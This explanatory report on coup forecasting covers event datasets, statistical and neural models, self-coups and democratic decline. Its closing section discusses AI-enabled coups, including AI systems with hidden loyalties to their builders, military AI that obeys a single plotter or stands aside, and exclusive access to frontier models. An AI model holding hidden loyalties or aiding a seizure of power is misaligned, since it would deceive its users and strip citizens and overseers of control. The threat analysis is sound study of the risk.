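| GDELT (Global Database of Events, Language and Tone) | Software | Every 15 minutes | Counts grow as it adds news sources |
| ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) | People | Weekly | Few threats or statements, and a later start in some regions |
| POLECAT, the successor to ICEWS | Software built on language models | Designed to be weekly | Short record and a new list of event types |

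Now that ICEWS has ended, a model trained on its counts can't simply switch to POLECAT, because differences in sources and definitions would look like sudden changes in the countries. A modeller has to compare the two datasets over the years they share and refit the model.

### Errors in the counts

The first source of error is the growing volume of news, which raises event counts. ICEWS had 18.5 million events for 1991–2013, and 16 million of them dated from 2001 onwards, largely because much more news had gone online. GDELT's counts also rise with the number of articles, so users commonly divide a country's count for each type of event by the worldwide count for that type.

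Coverage also varies widely between countries. Between 2001 and 2013, ICEWS recorded fewer than 300 events per million people in Cameroon and Madagascar and more than 40,000 per million in Israel and Lebanon. Beger and colleagues note that this could hide a link between protests and the fall of governments, since the media report small protests in stable countries and miss large ones elsewhere. They tried dividing event counts by each country's total, but this did not solve the problem.

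Software also misreads articles. Kallus (2014), in *Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data*, had online workers check samples of event data from the company Recorded Future. The software was right about 84 percent of the protests it found in English-language sources. It got the date right in 93 percent of English cases and 82 percent of simplified Chinese cases. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 22 percent of the English protest records have the wrong event or the wrong date. Software can also record one march as several if reports differ on the place or the organisers.

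### Separating the countries at risk from the rest

Beger and colleagues combined ICEWS counts with slower data to make monthly forecasts of irregular leadership changes in up to 168 countries. Their data contain 45 such changes from March 2001 to March 2014. Classic military coups made up about 35 percent of the irregular exits, and mass protests caused another 38 percent. The data include 16 of the 17 successful coups that Powell and Thyne list for the period but none of the 16 failed attempts, so a month with a failed coup counts as a month without an event.

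Their method, split-population duration regression, starts from the idea that some countries are not at risk at all. An ordinary duration model estimates how the chance of an event changes with the time since the last one, and it assumes that every country will have an event if it waits long enough. Including Sweden and Switzerland on these terms makes the estimated risk too low for countries like Mali. The split-population model adds a second equation for whether a country is at risk:

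monthly forecast = probability of being at risk × monthly risk for a country at risk.

The model has to infer the first term, since a quiet country may be immune or just lucky. Let *r* be the probability that a country is at risk and *S*(*t*) the chance that an at-risk country gets through *t* months without an event. The probability of seeing *t* quiet months is then

(1 − *r*) + *r* × *S*(*t*).

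Suppose *r* starts at 50 percent and that 60 percent of at-risk countries would get through 20 years without an irregular change. After 20 quiet years, the probability that the country is at risk is 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 37.5 percent. If at-risk countries have a 1 percent monthly risk, this country's monthly risk is about 0.4 percent.

The team put slow variables, such as income, in the equation for whether a country is at risk and most of the fast ones, such as protests, in the equation for timing. In one of their models, Thailand's probability of being at risk stayed at 1 throughout, so changes in event counts caused all the movement in its forecast. One weakness is that the training labels counted any country still quiet when the data ended as not at risk, so a country just short of its first coup would have served as a training example of an immune one.

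Beger and colleagues built seven such models on different themes, including protest, finance and leaders' characteristics, and weighted them by how well each forecast January 2010 to April 2012. The model of contagion between neighbouring countries got 68 percent of the weight, the one for internal conflict got 29 percent, and the other five shared 3 percent. The weighting period included the Arab Spring, when leaders fell in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen, which probably raised the contagion model's weight.

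The combined model's AUC-ROC of 0.839 comes from the following 23 months. Flagging every country-month with a forecast above 1 percent caught three irregular changes and raised 39 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 percent caught nine of eleven but raised 929 false alarms. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of changes in the test period as eight. With so few events, one more or less changes recall by about ten percentage points.

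At a stricter threshold over the whole 2001–14 period, 38 of the 77 false alarms fell within six months of a real change, and counting them as correct raises precision from 5 to 52 percent. But some of those alarms may have come after the change, too late to serve as warnings.

On 8 May 2014 the team also delivered a true forecast, with probabilities for April to September based on data up to March. Ukraine came first with 28 percent, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina (19), Yemen (10), Egypt (7) and Thailand (6). Thailand's army took power two weeks later. The top 20 forecasts add up to only about 1.2 expected changes, so the model wasn't predicting upheaval everywhere.

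### Crystal Cube

Crystal Cube replaces the regressions with a recurrent neural network, which reads a country's data month by month and carries a summary of earlier months forward. It uses GDELT counts and World Bank data to forecast irregular leadership changes in 167 countries, one to twelve months ahead. The developers trained it on data from 1999–2011, when there were 117 such changes, and tested it on data from 2012–20, when there were 94.

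These numbers are far higher than Beger and colleagues' 45 because the developers also counted milder events. They scored each change in leadership from 0 for a customary handover to 1 for a coup or assassination. David Cameron's resignation after the Brexit vote scored 0.2, and they report it as one of their correct forecasts. A model could therefore get good results on this list without being good at forecasting coups.

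For forecasts one month ahead, Crystal Cube, a recurrent neural network, had an AUC-ROC of 0.774, compared with 0.699 for a random forest. When a forecast also counted as correct if the change came up to 11 months later, the two scored about the same. Crystal Cube still did better on the precision-recall curve in both tests. It also had inputs that the forest lacked, since its developers had used other neural networks to compress thousands of variables into 90. Its advantage could come from these inputs as much as from the recurrent network.

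Crystal Cube also beat the Beger ensemble on the ensemble's own test months, but those months contain only about ten events. False alarms remain common. The developers chose a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 percent of quiet country-months in training. If that rate held in the test years, the network would have raised about 360 false alarms for 94 real changes.

The network's individual forecasts were mixed. In March 2019 the five countries with the highest scores were Sudan, the United Kingdom, France, Venezuela and Israel. Sudan's army removed Omar al-Bashir in April, and Theresa May announced her resignation in May. Nothing comparable happened in France. In Burkina Faso, which has a long record of coups, its warnings came too late or it missed the changes.

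### Using news topics to forecast violence

A model can also use the topics of news articles instead of coded events. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes the method behind conflictforecast.org, which publishes monthly forecasts for more than 170 countries. The method draws on more than five million articles since 1989 from sources such as BBC Monitor and the Associated Press. An algorithm sorts their vocabulary into 15 topics, each a set of words that tend to appear together, and estimates each topic's share of each article, so nobody has to decide in advance which kinds of news signal danger.

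Each country's share of news on a topic is a weighted average over past months:

topic share = Σ 0.8^*k* *w*ₖ *x*ₖ / Σ 0.8^*k* *w*ₖ,

where *x*ₖ is the topic's share of the news *k* months ago and *w*ₖ is the amount of news that month. News from three months ago counts about half as much as equally plentiful news from this month. A random forest combines these shares with the record of past violence to forecast the next 3 and 12 months.

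The forecasts cover deaths in fighting between organised groups or in attacks on civilians. They don't count bloodless coups, so they are at best a predictor for a coup model, but they are still a useful test of what news adds. For armed conflict within 12 months, the full model has a precision above 80 percent at a recall of 50 percent. When Mueller and colleagues looked only at countries with more than five years of peace, precision fell to about 20 percent at a recall of 20 percent. In these countries, a model that used only news did relatively better, and its few highest-risk forecasts were sometimes better than the full model's.

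The news-only model also raises many more false alarms. In forecasts of whether violence would escalate within three months, it caught 82 percent of escalations, while the full model caught 71 percent. But when nothing changed, it was right only 52 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the full model. It made about 50 extra errors for each extra escalation it caught.

Anyone who adds these topic shares to a coup model should save each monthly release. The algorithm refits its topics as new articles arrive and recalculates the shares for old ones, so today's topic shares for 2015 depend partly on news published later. A model tested on them as if it were forecasting in 2015 would be using information that wasn't available then.

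### Public protests and secret plots

News helps most when people announce their plans. In June 2013, Egyptians were openly organising protests against President Mohamed Morsi for 30 June, the anniversary of his taking office. Kallus trained a random forest on news and Twitter posts, including mentions of future protests. From 6 June, more than three weeks ahead, it consistently forecast significant protests around the anniversary. The army removed Morsi on 3 July, but the model was not designed to forecast coups, and anyone reading Egyptian news already expected the protests.

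Coup plotters depend on secrecy, and event data can't include a dispute until somebody reports it, which may not happen until soldiers have already moved. For example, a dispute inside the palace over the job of the head of the Presidential Guard reportedly set off Niger's 2023 coup. Event data are more useful when unrest comes first, as in Madagascar in 2025, where soldiers turned on the president after weeks of protests.

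A rough calculation shows how much warning protests could give. Suppose protests surge in 5 percent of country-months and that half of all coup attempts happen in those months. With a base rate of one attempt in 750 country-months, the risk in a month with a surge is

0.5 × (1/750) / 0.05 = 1.3 percent.

That is ten times the base rate, but about 74 out of 75 surges would still pass without a coup attempt. The other half of the attempts would happen without a surge. A modeller can check the real figures by splitting past attempts by whether they followed public unrest and scoring the forecasts for each group. An average over both groups could hide a complete failure to forecast palace coups.

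### A forecast made after the coup

The African Union, which monitors threats to its members' governments, could in principle run such a system itself. *Predicting coups in real time* (Masunda, 2025) proposes a random forest that would combine GDELT and World Bank data with intelligence reports. The paper's main example is Guinea, where Colonel Mamady Doumbouya overthrew President Alpha Condé on 5 September 2021. According to the paper, the model would probably have detected rising risk from 2020 and warned of the coup three to six months ahead.

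The paper lists warning signs for Guinea but gives no probability for any month before the coup and no score for a fitted coup model. The high accuracy figures it quotes for random forests come from other studies. The warning signs are plausible. Condé had changed the constitution to win a third term, bread prices had risen by a third, the government had cut army funding, and Doumbouya had complained that his unit lacked resources. But Masunda chose these signs after the coup had happened.

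A fair test would measure how often the same signs appeared where no coup followed. Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire also won a disputed third term in October 2020, and nobody overthrew him. To test the forecast, a modeller would use the data as they stood in August 2021, fit the forest only to earlier coups, and rank all 55 African Union members. Guinea's rank would then show how many countries had a higher forecast risk. Some inputs, such as an index of military satisfaction, might not exist for most of those countries.

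### Comparing a country with its own past

A chronically unstable country can stay near the top of a ranking for years, so it is hard to tell from the ranking when its situation has worsened. The LSE students' z-score shows the change by comparing a country's risk with its own average.

If Mali's annual risk averages 8 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, a rise to 14 percent gives a z-score of 2. If Denmark's risk averages 0.1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.02 points, a rise to 0.15 percent gives a z-score of 2.5. Denmark has the higher z-score although Mali's risk is more than 90 times as high, so a z-score is useful only alongside the probability. The average and standard deviation must come only from earlier years, or the score will include information that was not available at the time of the forecast.

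In the LSE project's example, Haiti had a z-score of 1.57 in 2024 before a change of leader that wasn't a coup under Powell and Thyne's rules. If z-scores followed a normal distribution, an alarm set at that level and checked every month in 170 countries would go off about 120 times a year, while there are perhaps four coup attempts a year.

Measuring each country against itself also makes the task harder, because a model can no longer score well just by knowing which places are usually dangerous. Kallus defined a significant protest as one with nearly three times the country's usual coverage, and his model had an AUC-ROC of 0.78. The AUC-ROC rose to 0.91 when he forecast protests by city and used a single standard for all cities. Part of the gain came from more local data, but Cairo alone accounted for 23 percent of the significant protests in the training data.

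### Language models as coders and forecasters

Language models can improve event data by reading reports that confuse older software, which often relies on lists of phrases. The gain is easy to measure by comparing both systems with a few hundred reports coded by hand. Kallus reported 84 percent precision for protests. A language model with 95 percent precision would cut the false records from 16 in every 100 to five. To test whether this also improves coup forecasts, a modeller can refit the coup model with the new counts and score it on later years. Language models can't recover events in Cameroon or Madagascar that no outlet covered.

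A language model can also forecast directly, given recent news and a question such as whether Guinea-Bissau will have a coup attempt within three months. Past coups are a poor test of this, because a model trained on text from 2025 was probably trained on reports of every earlier coup, and withholding articles published after the forecast date doesn't remove what it learned. A fair test can include only events after the training data end. For a model whose data end in December 2024, that leaves the four or so attempts of 2025 and 2026. With four cases, an AUC-ROC of 0.81 has a margin of error of about 0.26, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.55, barely better than chance, to a perfect 1. A better approach is to record the model's forecasts for every country each month from now on, along with those of a simple baseline, and score both as coups occur.

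## Covering self-coups and gradual power grabs by incumbents

Better news data can't help a model forecast events that its coup list leaves out. Powell and Thyne's list excludes self-coups, so a model fitted to it counts 2024 in South Korea as a year without a coup attempt. The list also excludes executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader gradually removes checks on their own power, often by formally legal means.

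The gap matters most for democracies. John Chin and Joe Wright, who helped create Colpus, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that coups were the leading cause of democratic breakdown during the Cold War, but that self-coups have been the leading cause since the early 1990s. A third of all self-coup attempts by elected leaders since the Second World War came in the decade before the article.

### Why the usual predictors don't help

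Adding self-coups to the list would not be enough, because the strongest predictors of coups mostly measure the army's opportunity to remove a leader. In the LSE project, military influence in government was by far the strongest predictor. A president who wants to close parliament needs officers to obey him against other institutions, or at least stand aside, and none of the usual predictors measures whether they would. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* records only two attempts by leaders to overstay their terms in 630 country-years of military rule, compared with 27 in 1,642 country-years of presidential democracy.

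The LSE model missed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. A narrow definition of a coup can't explain the Capitol miss, because the students used the Cline Center's list, which includes that attack. A more likely reason is that most events on the list are ordinary coups. A single model fitted to the whole list will mainly reflect the conditions for ordinary coups, and few of those conditions are present in the United States.

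The students see this as a limit of structural models, which they say can't detect crises driven by political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms. That is too pessimistic about electoral norms, since researchers survey experts about them every year and have built forecasts from the answers.

The two events also differ because Donald Trump was still president in January 2021. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) concluded, partly from sworn testimony to Congress, that he had tried to displace the legislature's authority, so the attack has both the auto-coup and dissident labels.

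Jair Bolsonaro had already left office when his supporters stormed government buildings in Brasília, so that event was not a self-coup. The alleged plot to keep him in power dates from the weeks before the attack. *'Self-coup' bids inspired by Trump*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that Brazil's federal police indicted him and 36 former associates over the plot. The Supreme Court convicted him in September 2025. The Cline Center first listed an attempted coup in Brazil in December 2022 and reclassified it as a conspiracy in February 2024. Leaving conspiracies out of a model is normally sensible, but it would exclude this case.

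### South Korea under five definitions

President Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours, from 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024 until he announced at about 4:30 am that he would lift it, as *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* recounts. Besides banning political activity, his decree put the media under military control, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. Whether those six hours were a coup, a self-coup or neither depends on the definition:

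- Powell and Thyne's definition excludes it, because nobody tried to remove the president.
- Chin and Wright count it. They require a concrete, observable and illegal step by a leader against others in the regime, with the aim of staying longer or gaining power. South Korea's Constitutional Court later supplied evidence of illegality. On 4 April 2025 it unanimously upheld Yoon's impeachment and ruled that the decree had violated constitutional procedure, as GIGA, a German research institute, reports.
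- It fits the Cline Center's definition of an auto-coup, which includes using illegal means to make a legislature powerless.
- It doesn't fit the definition in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which covers only leaders who extend their time in office beyond the original limit. The decree left the end of Yoon's term unchanged.
- It probably doesn't fit the definition used by Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*. They count events that significantly reduce the constraints on a leader's power, and in this case the constraints held.

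The last of these definitions counts only moves that did weaken the constraints, so a list based on it leaves out many failed attempts. A model fitted to that list estimates the risk of a successful power grab rather than the risk of an attempt.

Yoon's attempt in South Korea was unusual among self-coups partly because it involved an emergency declaration. Chin and Wright find that only a quarter of attempts in democracies do, while attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections are much more common. Yoon also seems to have acted without the prior support of his own party's leaders, and 18 of its 108 legislators joined the vote against him. Lee's *Not Too Unrealistic a Future of Liberal Democracy* contrasts the episode with the gradual decline more typical of recent democratic crises.

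### Counting self-coups

*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) combined eight international datasets with original research to list self-coups that were both sudden and illegal. It found that existing sources disagreed even about where and when self-coups had happened. The totals below show how much the sources differ.

| List | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Sudden or gradual power grabs by leaders, in democracies and autocracies | 1918–2019 | 495 events, 279 leaders |
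| Goldsmith | Sudden, illegal power grabs by leaders | 1950–2022 | 147 events |
| *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, earlier version | Leaders extending their time in office | 1945–2024 | 110 attempts, 87 successful |
| *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, final version | The same, coded more strictly | 1945–2023 | 83 attempts, 64 successful |
| Chin and Wright | Illegal power grabs by elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 attempts |
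| Cline Center | Auto-coups, as one type within a wider coup list | 1945–2026 | No separate headline total |

Baturo and Tolstrup include both democracies and autocracies in one list because leaders in both use similar methods, such as closing parliaments or avoiding term limits. Their examples are Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Xi Jinping in China. A long takeover can also turn one kind of regime into the other, as happened under Hugo Chávez in Venezuela.

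The dissertation started with Baturo and Tolstrup's 279 cases, dropped 229 in which the leader had not tried to stay in office longer, and added 33 from other sources. The earlier version kept 95 of the 279. Of the 27 attempts that were in the earlier version but not the final one, 25 were in Africa or Latin America, so a model fitted to the final version would probably estimate a lower risk in those regions.

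Most recorded self-coups succeed. The success rate is 77 percent in the dissertation and above 80 percent in Chin and Wright's data, compared with about half for ordinary coups. Incumbents already control state money and institutions, and many can make their moves look legal. But the way researchers record self-coups may inflate these rates. The dissertation usually dates an extension by a decisive moment, such as a constitutional amendment or a referendum, so a leader who floated the idea and gave up before any vote could easily go unrecorded. This may be part of why all ten of its listed attempts to abolish term limits succeeded.

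### What predicts an attempt to overstay

The dissertation also fits a logistic regression to 78 attempts in 9,434 country-years from 1945 to 2018. Ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate risk with so few events, so the dissertation relies on a bias-reduced version that penalises extreme estimates.

Regime type is the strongest predictor of self-coup attempts. At the same score on Polity, a democracy scale from −10 to +10, the odds of an attempt are 4.9 times as high in a presidential democracy as in a dictatorship run by a dominant party. They are 2.1 times as high in a personalist dictatorship, where one person controls the army and policy, as in a dominant-party one. Each extra Polity point lowers the odds by about 9 percent. Income, growth, political violence and the leader's time in office have no significant effect, although income and growth are standard predictors in coup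 models.

The estimate for presidential democracies is easy to misread. The dissertation puts their risk at about 4.7 percent a year when every other variable is at its average. Most presidential democracies have a higher democracy score than the average country, which lowers their risk. The raw counts give a better idea of real countries:

| Regime | Country-years | Attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years |
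|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist dictatorship | 1,308 | 26 | 2.0 |
| Presidential democracy | 1,642 | 27 | 1.6 |
| Dominant-party dictatorship | 2,312 | 19 | 0.8 |
| Military regime | 630 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Parliamentary democracy | 2,368 | 1 | 0.04 |

The dissertation finds no significant difference between parliamentary democracies and dominant-party dictatorships, but a forecaster shouldn't treat them as equally risky. Parliamentary democracies had one attempt in 2,368 country-years, far below the rate in dictatorships. The regression can't separate the effect of the parliamentary system from that of a high democracy score, since the two usually occur together.

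These results come from fitting the model to the whole period, so none of the predictors has passed the removal test on new data. The time left before a leader reaches a term limit is another promising predictor. The dissertation suggests that the risk rises as the end of the term approaches, but doesn't test this. Forecasters can calculate the time left in advance, and it changes every year, unlike regime type.

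### Forecasting a fall in democracy

The most developed forecasts of this kind cover a broader outcome. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks experts on each country to rate its elections, courts, media and other institutions, and sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. Its *V-Forecast* estimates each country's risk of an "adverse regime transition", a drop of at least one category, within two years.

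The project uses more than 400 variables, all lagged by a year, and averages three models: a penalised logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient-boosted forest similar to XGBoost. The team tested them by rolling the training window forward a year at a time, first training on data for 1970–2009 and forecasting 2011–12.

In these tests the combined model had an AUC-ROC of 0.85 and an AUC-PR of 0.45. V-Dem puts the AUC-PR of a forecast based on the base rate alone at about 0.04, which would make the model's score 11 times higher. But if 4 percent is the annual rate, the two-year rate would be closer to 8 percent and the improvement less than sixfold. That would still be at least as large as Beger and Ward's fourfold improvement for coup attempts.

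Part of the model's success may come from countries just above a cut-off, where a small change in the ratings can cause a drop. Democracy Without Borders describes a "grey zone" of countries that V-Dem can't confidently classify as democracies or autocracies. A fair baseline would rank countries by their distance from the cut-off below them. If the full model barely beat that ranking, most of its 400 variables would be unnecessary.

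The outcome has two flaws for forecasting self-coups. First, it includes the effects of ordinary coups. For example, V-Dem's 2025 report lists Niger and Gabon, where soldiers took power in 2023, among the countries that moved from electoral to closed autocracy. Second, it leaves out closed autocracies because they can't drop any further, so the forecast could not have flagged China before Xi removed the presidential term limit in 2018.

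V-Dem has also forecast changes in democratic space, which shrinks when limits tighten on activities such as voting, organising and reporting. Its Democratic Space Barometer made separate two-year forecasts of openings and closings for several areas of political life. These could show an assessor which areas are under pressure, unlike a single drop in category.

The adverse-transition forecasts cover 2022–23 and use version 12 of V-Dem's data, which is now at version 16. There seems to be no later edition, but the forecast period is over, so anyone can now score them against what happened. V-Dem's 2025 report introduced a watchlist of countries that it describes as showing early signs of change. Seven of them showed signs of decline, including Slovakia, Slovenia and Cyprus. The watchlist gives no probabilities, so a user can count its hits and false alarms but can't check its calibration.

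V-Dem also records episodes of autocratization, or sustained declines in democracy. It counts an episode once a country's electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, has fallen by at least 0.1 in total. Nearly a quarter of the 179 countries V-Dem covers were in such an episode in 2025. *Democracy, Backsliding and the Need for a Weekly Radar*, a post on the blog Compossible, gives the number as 44. Six of the ten new cases were in Europe and North America, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, the kind of countries that coup models rate as very safe.

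### Where erosion becomes a seizure

Researchers disagree about how to treat legal changes that benefit the leader who makes them. In 2017 President Evo Morales of Bolivia obtained a court-approved extension of presidential term limits. Chin and Wright don't call this a self-coup, because the procedure was constitutional. The earlier version of *Leadership Transitions and Survival* argues that a legitimate change to the rules should apply only to later leaders, so an extension that benefits the incumbent is suspect even if legal.

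Both positions lead to awkward results. The dissertation's approach puts Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who served a second term as Brazil's president after a rule change and then stepped down, in the same category as a president for life. Chin and Wright's approach favors leaders who capture the courts first. Daniel Ortega's route to unlimited terms in Nicaragua, for example, began with a 2009 Supreme Court ruling.

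A workable rule for assessors is to record a seizure only if they can identify a dated act that existing law did not allow. If a court approved the act, they should check whether the leader had recently replaced its judges and, if so, mark the case as disputed. Under this rule, Yoon's decree is a seizure and Morales's extension is at most a disputed case.

Many power grabs have no such date, which is the main argument for forecasting a continuous measure. Suppose a model counts an event when a country's score on a democracy index drops below 0.5. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts, but a fall from 0.85 to 0.55 doesn't, although it is 15 times as large. A model that forecasts the change in the score weights each fall by its size. It can also learn from thousands of country-years, whereas a model of self-coups has fewer than a hundred positive cases.

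The dissertation offers some evidence that how the decline unfolds over time matters. Polity scores fall sharply after ordinary coups but typically return to their earlier level within two years, whereas they fall and stay down after leaders overstay in office.

A continuous measure also has weaknesses. V-Dem's scores describe the situation on 31 December, so an attempt that starts and fails within one night may barely affect them. The scores also depend on judgement, although typically five or more experts rate each indicator. Most countries' scores barely move in a given year, so a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat, and the model should also be tested separately on large falls. It makes sense to forecast the score for gradual erosion and keep a yes-or-no outcome for sudden seizures of power.

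### Combining the two risks

The assessor should fit one model to attempts to remove the leader and another to self-coups, each with its own predictors. Both models must cover the same countries and the same length of time. To compare with an annual forecast, for example, the assessor would convert an 8 percent risk over two years to 1 − √0.92, or about 4.1 percent a year. No event should count in both models, so the assessor has to remove drops in democracy that followed a coup from the self-coup list and assign any event with two labels, such as the Capitol attack, to one list.

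With *c* for the annual risk of a coup attempt and *s* for the annual risk of a self-coup attempt,

risk of either = *c* + *s* − risk of both in the same year.

If the two events are independent, the risk of both is *c* × *s*, so the risk of at least one is *c* + *s* − *c* × *s*. They probably aren't independent, but this hardly matters at low risks, because the risk of at least one always lies between the larger of the two risks and their sum. If *c* is 4 percent and *s* is 2 percent, it must be between 4 and 6 percent.

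Suppose a hypothetical presidential democracy has a coup risk of 0.3 percent, the rate among unflagged countries in the earlier threshold example, and a democracy score five points below that of a typical presidential democracy. Those five points multiply the odds of an attempt to overstay by 1/0.91^5, or 1.6, which raises the risk from the raw rate of 1.6 percent to about 2.6 percent. By comparison, a hypothetical military regime has the flagged countries' coup risk of 3.7 percent and the raw 0.3 percent risk of an attempt to overstay.

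| Annual risk | Presidential democracy | Military regime |
|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Self-coup attempt | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Either | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Either, and it succeeds | 2.2% | 2.1% |

A model that covers only coups would rate the military regime as 12 times riskier than the other country. Including self-coups lowers the ratio to 1.4. If half of coup attempts and 77 percent of self-coup attempts succeed, the two countries have almost the same risk of a successful coup or self-coup.

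The assessor should publish all three figures for attempts, because the combined one doesn't show whether the danger comes from the officers or from the president. The self-coup figure also needs a wide margin of error, because it starts from 27 attempts. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate for presidential democracies could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.3 percent.

The link between self-coups and coups matters more over several years. In 2009 President Mamadou Tandja of Niger tried to stay for a third term by dissolving the court that opposed him and calling a referendum, and the army overthrew him in 2010. The earlier version of the dissertation cites a finding that about 62 percent of leaders who extended their terms in non-democracies since 1945 were later ousted or assassinated in office. A coup model that forecasts more than one year should therefore include a recent self-coup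 as a predictor, and the removal test can show whether it improves the forecast.

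## Deciding how far past coups can inform AI-enabled ones

Models of coups and self-coups are fitted to past cases, none of which was AI-enabled. The assessor has to judge which patterns in the data would still hold if plotters could rely on AI. This depends on how AI would help them.

### The Forethought report

The fullest account of the threat is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that such systems were far more capable than any that existed, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

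They name three risk factors that would make a small group less dependent on other people's cooperation:

- AI systems that replace staff might obey only one leader. A president who gives an illegal order today depends on people who can refuse, delay or tell the press.
- AI systems might have hidden loyalties. Somebody involved in building them could make them serve that person while they appear to serve their users.
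- A few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would give them an advantage over everyone who might resist.

The first two factors matter only if governments or armed forces use AI widely. The third, exclusive access, could be dangerous even in a country whose government uses little AI, so a measure of government adoption can't stand in for all three. The factors also reinforce each other. For instance, people with exclusive access to the best systems could more easily create hidden loyalties that outsiders couldn't detect.

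AI has become more capable since April 2025, especially at hacking. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave access only to its own staff and selected customers and partners. This was a safety measure, but it shows that a company can already decide who uses its strongest systems.

Forethought thinks heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. An attempt by company executives would not appear in coup or self-coup data unless the executives had allies inside the state.

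The report also separates coups that rely on AI-run armed forces from conventional coups and gradual power grabs that AI makes easier. This distinction matters most for an assessor because past cases are a much better guide to conventional coups.

### Why past coups may be a poor guide

Existing models estimate that rich democracies are among the countries with the lowest coup risk, and shocks barely change those estimates. If AI caused a crisis in the United States, the risk estimated by the model by Cebotari and colleagues would probably change very little.

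Forethought expects serious coup risk in established democracies because AI could remove the protection they get from soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If machines replaced many of those soldiers, the protection would depend on how the machines were programmed. A country's income and democracy score could stay the same, so a model that relies on them would not reflect the change.

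Past coups involving companies are also a poor guide to AI-enabled ones. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson says that the companies known for arranging coups were mostly rich American firms operating in poor countries, such as the fruit company behind the term "banana republic". He knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup with its own weapons. Manufacturers needed soldiers to operate the weapons, and several suppliers would have had to collude. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and having only one to three leading AI companies could make collusion less of an obstacle.

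Davidson expects the danger to appear and be settled within about four years, possibly without an election in between, so annual data that come out a year late would be of little use.

Finally, coup datasets might miss some of the worst outcomes. Davidson thinks China and Russia face a very large risk of a leader using AI to make his rule permanent. But their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power, so there might be no illegal act for a dataset to record. A model could correctly forecast no coup in such a country while its people lost any remaining chance of changing their government.

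### What may carry over

Davidson believes that people who seize power with AI will do so mainly because they want power, as others have before them. He doubts that anyone is planning an AI-enabled coup today. He expects leaders to extend their control in small steps and to consider seizing power only if it becomes feasible. Ordinary coup plotters also wait until they have a good chance of success.

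Weak checks on leaders should also remain a warning sign. Davidson thinks mature democracies are well protected against military coups but less protected against elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela. Courts, legislatures and a free press would be among the institutions best able to stop a president from making military AI loyal to him. Data on self-coups and democratic decline are therefore more relevant to power grabs by elected leaders than data on military coups.

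Splits among insiders could still decide the outcome. A company head might face opposition from the board, engineers or rival firms, just as a general might from other generals. If several companies had equally capable AI, people from more than one company might have to conspire, which Davidson considers much less likely than an attempt by one person.

Plotters would also still have to convince others that they would win. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power* by Naunihal Singh, who argues that most soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and be on the winning side. Coup-makers therefore seize broadcasters and important buildings to make victory look certain. A tenth of an army can succeed if the rest believe that everyone else has accepted the new leader.

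Davidson applies similar reasoning to machines. If 10 percent of a country's military AI systems obeyed a plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that might be enough for the coup to succeed. But a machine programmed to do nothing would do so whether or not the coup seemed to be winning. Singh's account therefore becomes less useful as machines replace soldiers, although it would still apply to the remaining officers and to the public.

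AI may also reduce a new government's need for public cooperation after a coup. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. With sufficiently capable AI, such a government might replace the people who refused to work with it. Past coups therefore give some idea of how AI-enabled attempts might begin, but may overstate how easily the new rulers could be forced out.

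### How AI might change each predictor

The table gives a judgement for each standard predictor. Nobody has the data to test these judgements yet.

| Predictor | Usual link to coups | Possible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recent coups | Higher risk | Still useful for ordinary coups, but uninformative about countries that have never had one |
| Income | Lower risk in richer countries | Less protection, if rich countries are first to automate their armed forces |
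| Growth | Lower risk when growth is strong | Less protection, if output grows while many people lose their jobs |
| Young population | Higher risk | Unclear, since job losses could add to discontent but AI-run policing could contain it |
| Democracy | Lower risk in full democracies | Less protection, where it depends on officials refusing illegal orders |
| Protests and strikes | Higher risk | Possibly more frequent, but less able to bring down a ruler who can replace strikers |
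| Military influence in government | Higher risk | Less important, if control passes from officers to those who run the software |
| Military spending | Disputed | Even harder to interpret, since buying machines doesn't keep officers content as higher pay might |
| Coup-proofing | Disputed | Less useful, if rival units depend on the same AI supplier |
| Elections | Risk changes around them | Unclear, since AI could help a leader win without an illegal act |
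| Coups in neighbouring countries | Disputed | Less relevant, if access to AI matters more than geography |

Income is the most serious problem, because wealth lowers a country's predicted coup risk but could also give it the most advanced AI. Adding an AI variable doesn't solve this, since there are no AI-enabled coups to provide the data to estimate whether income still protects countries.

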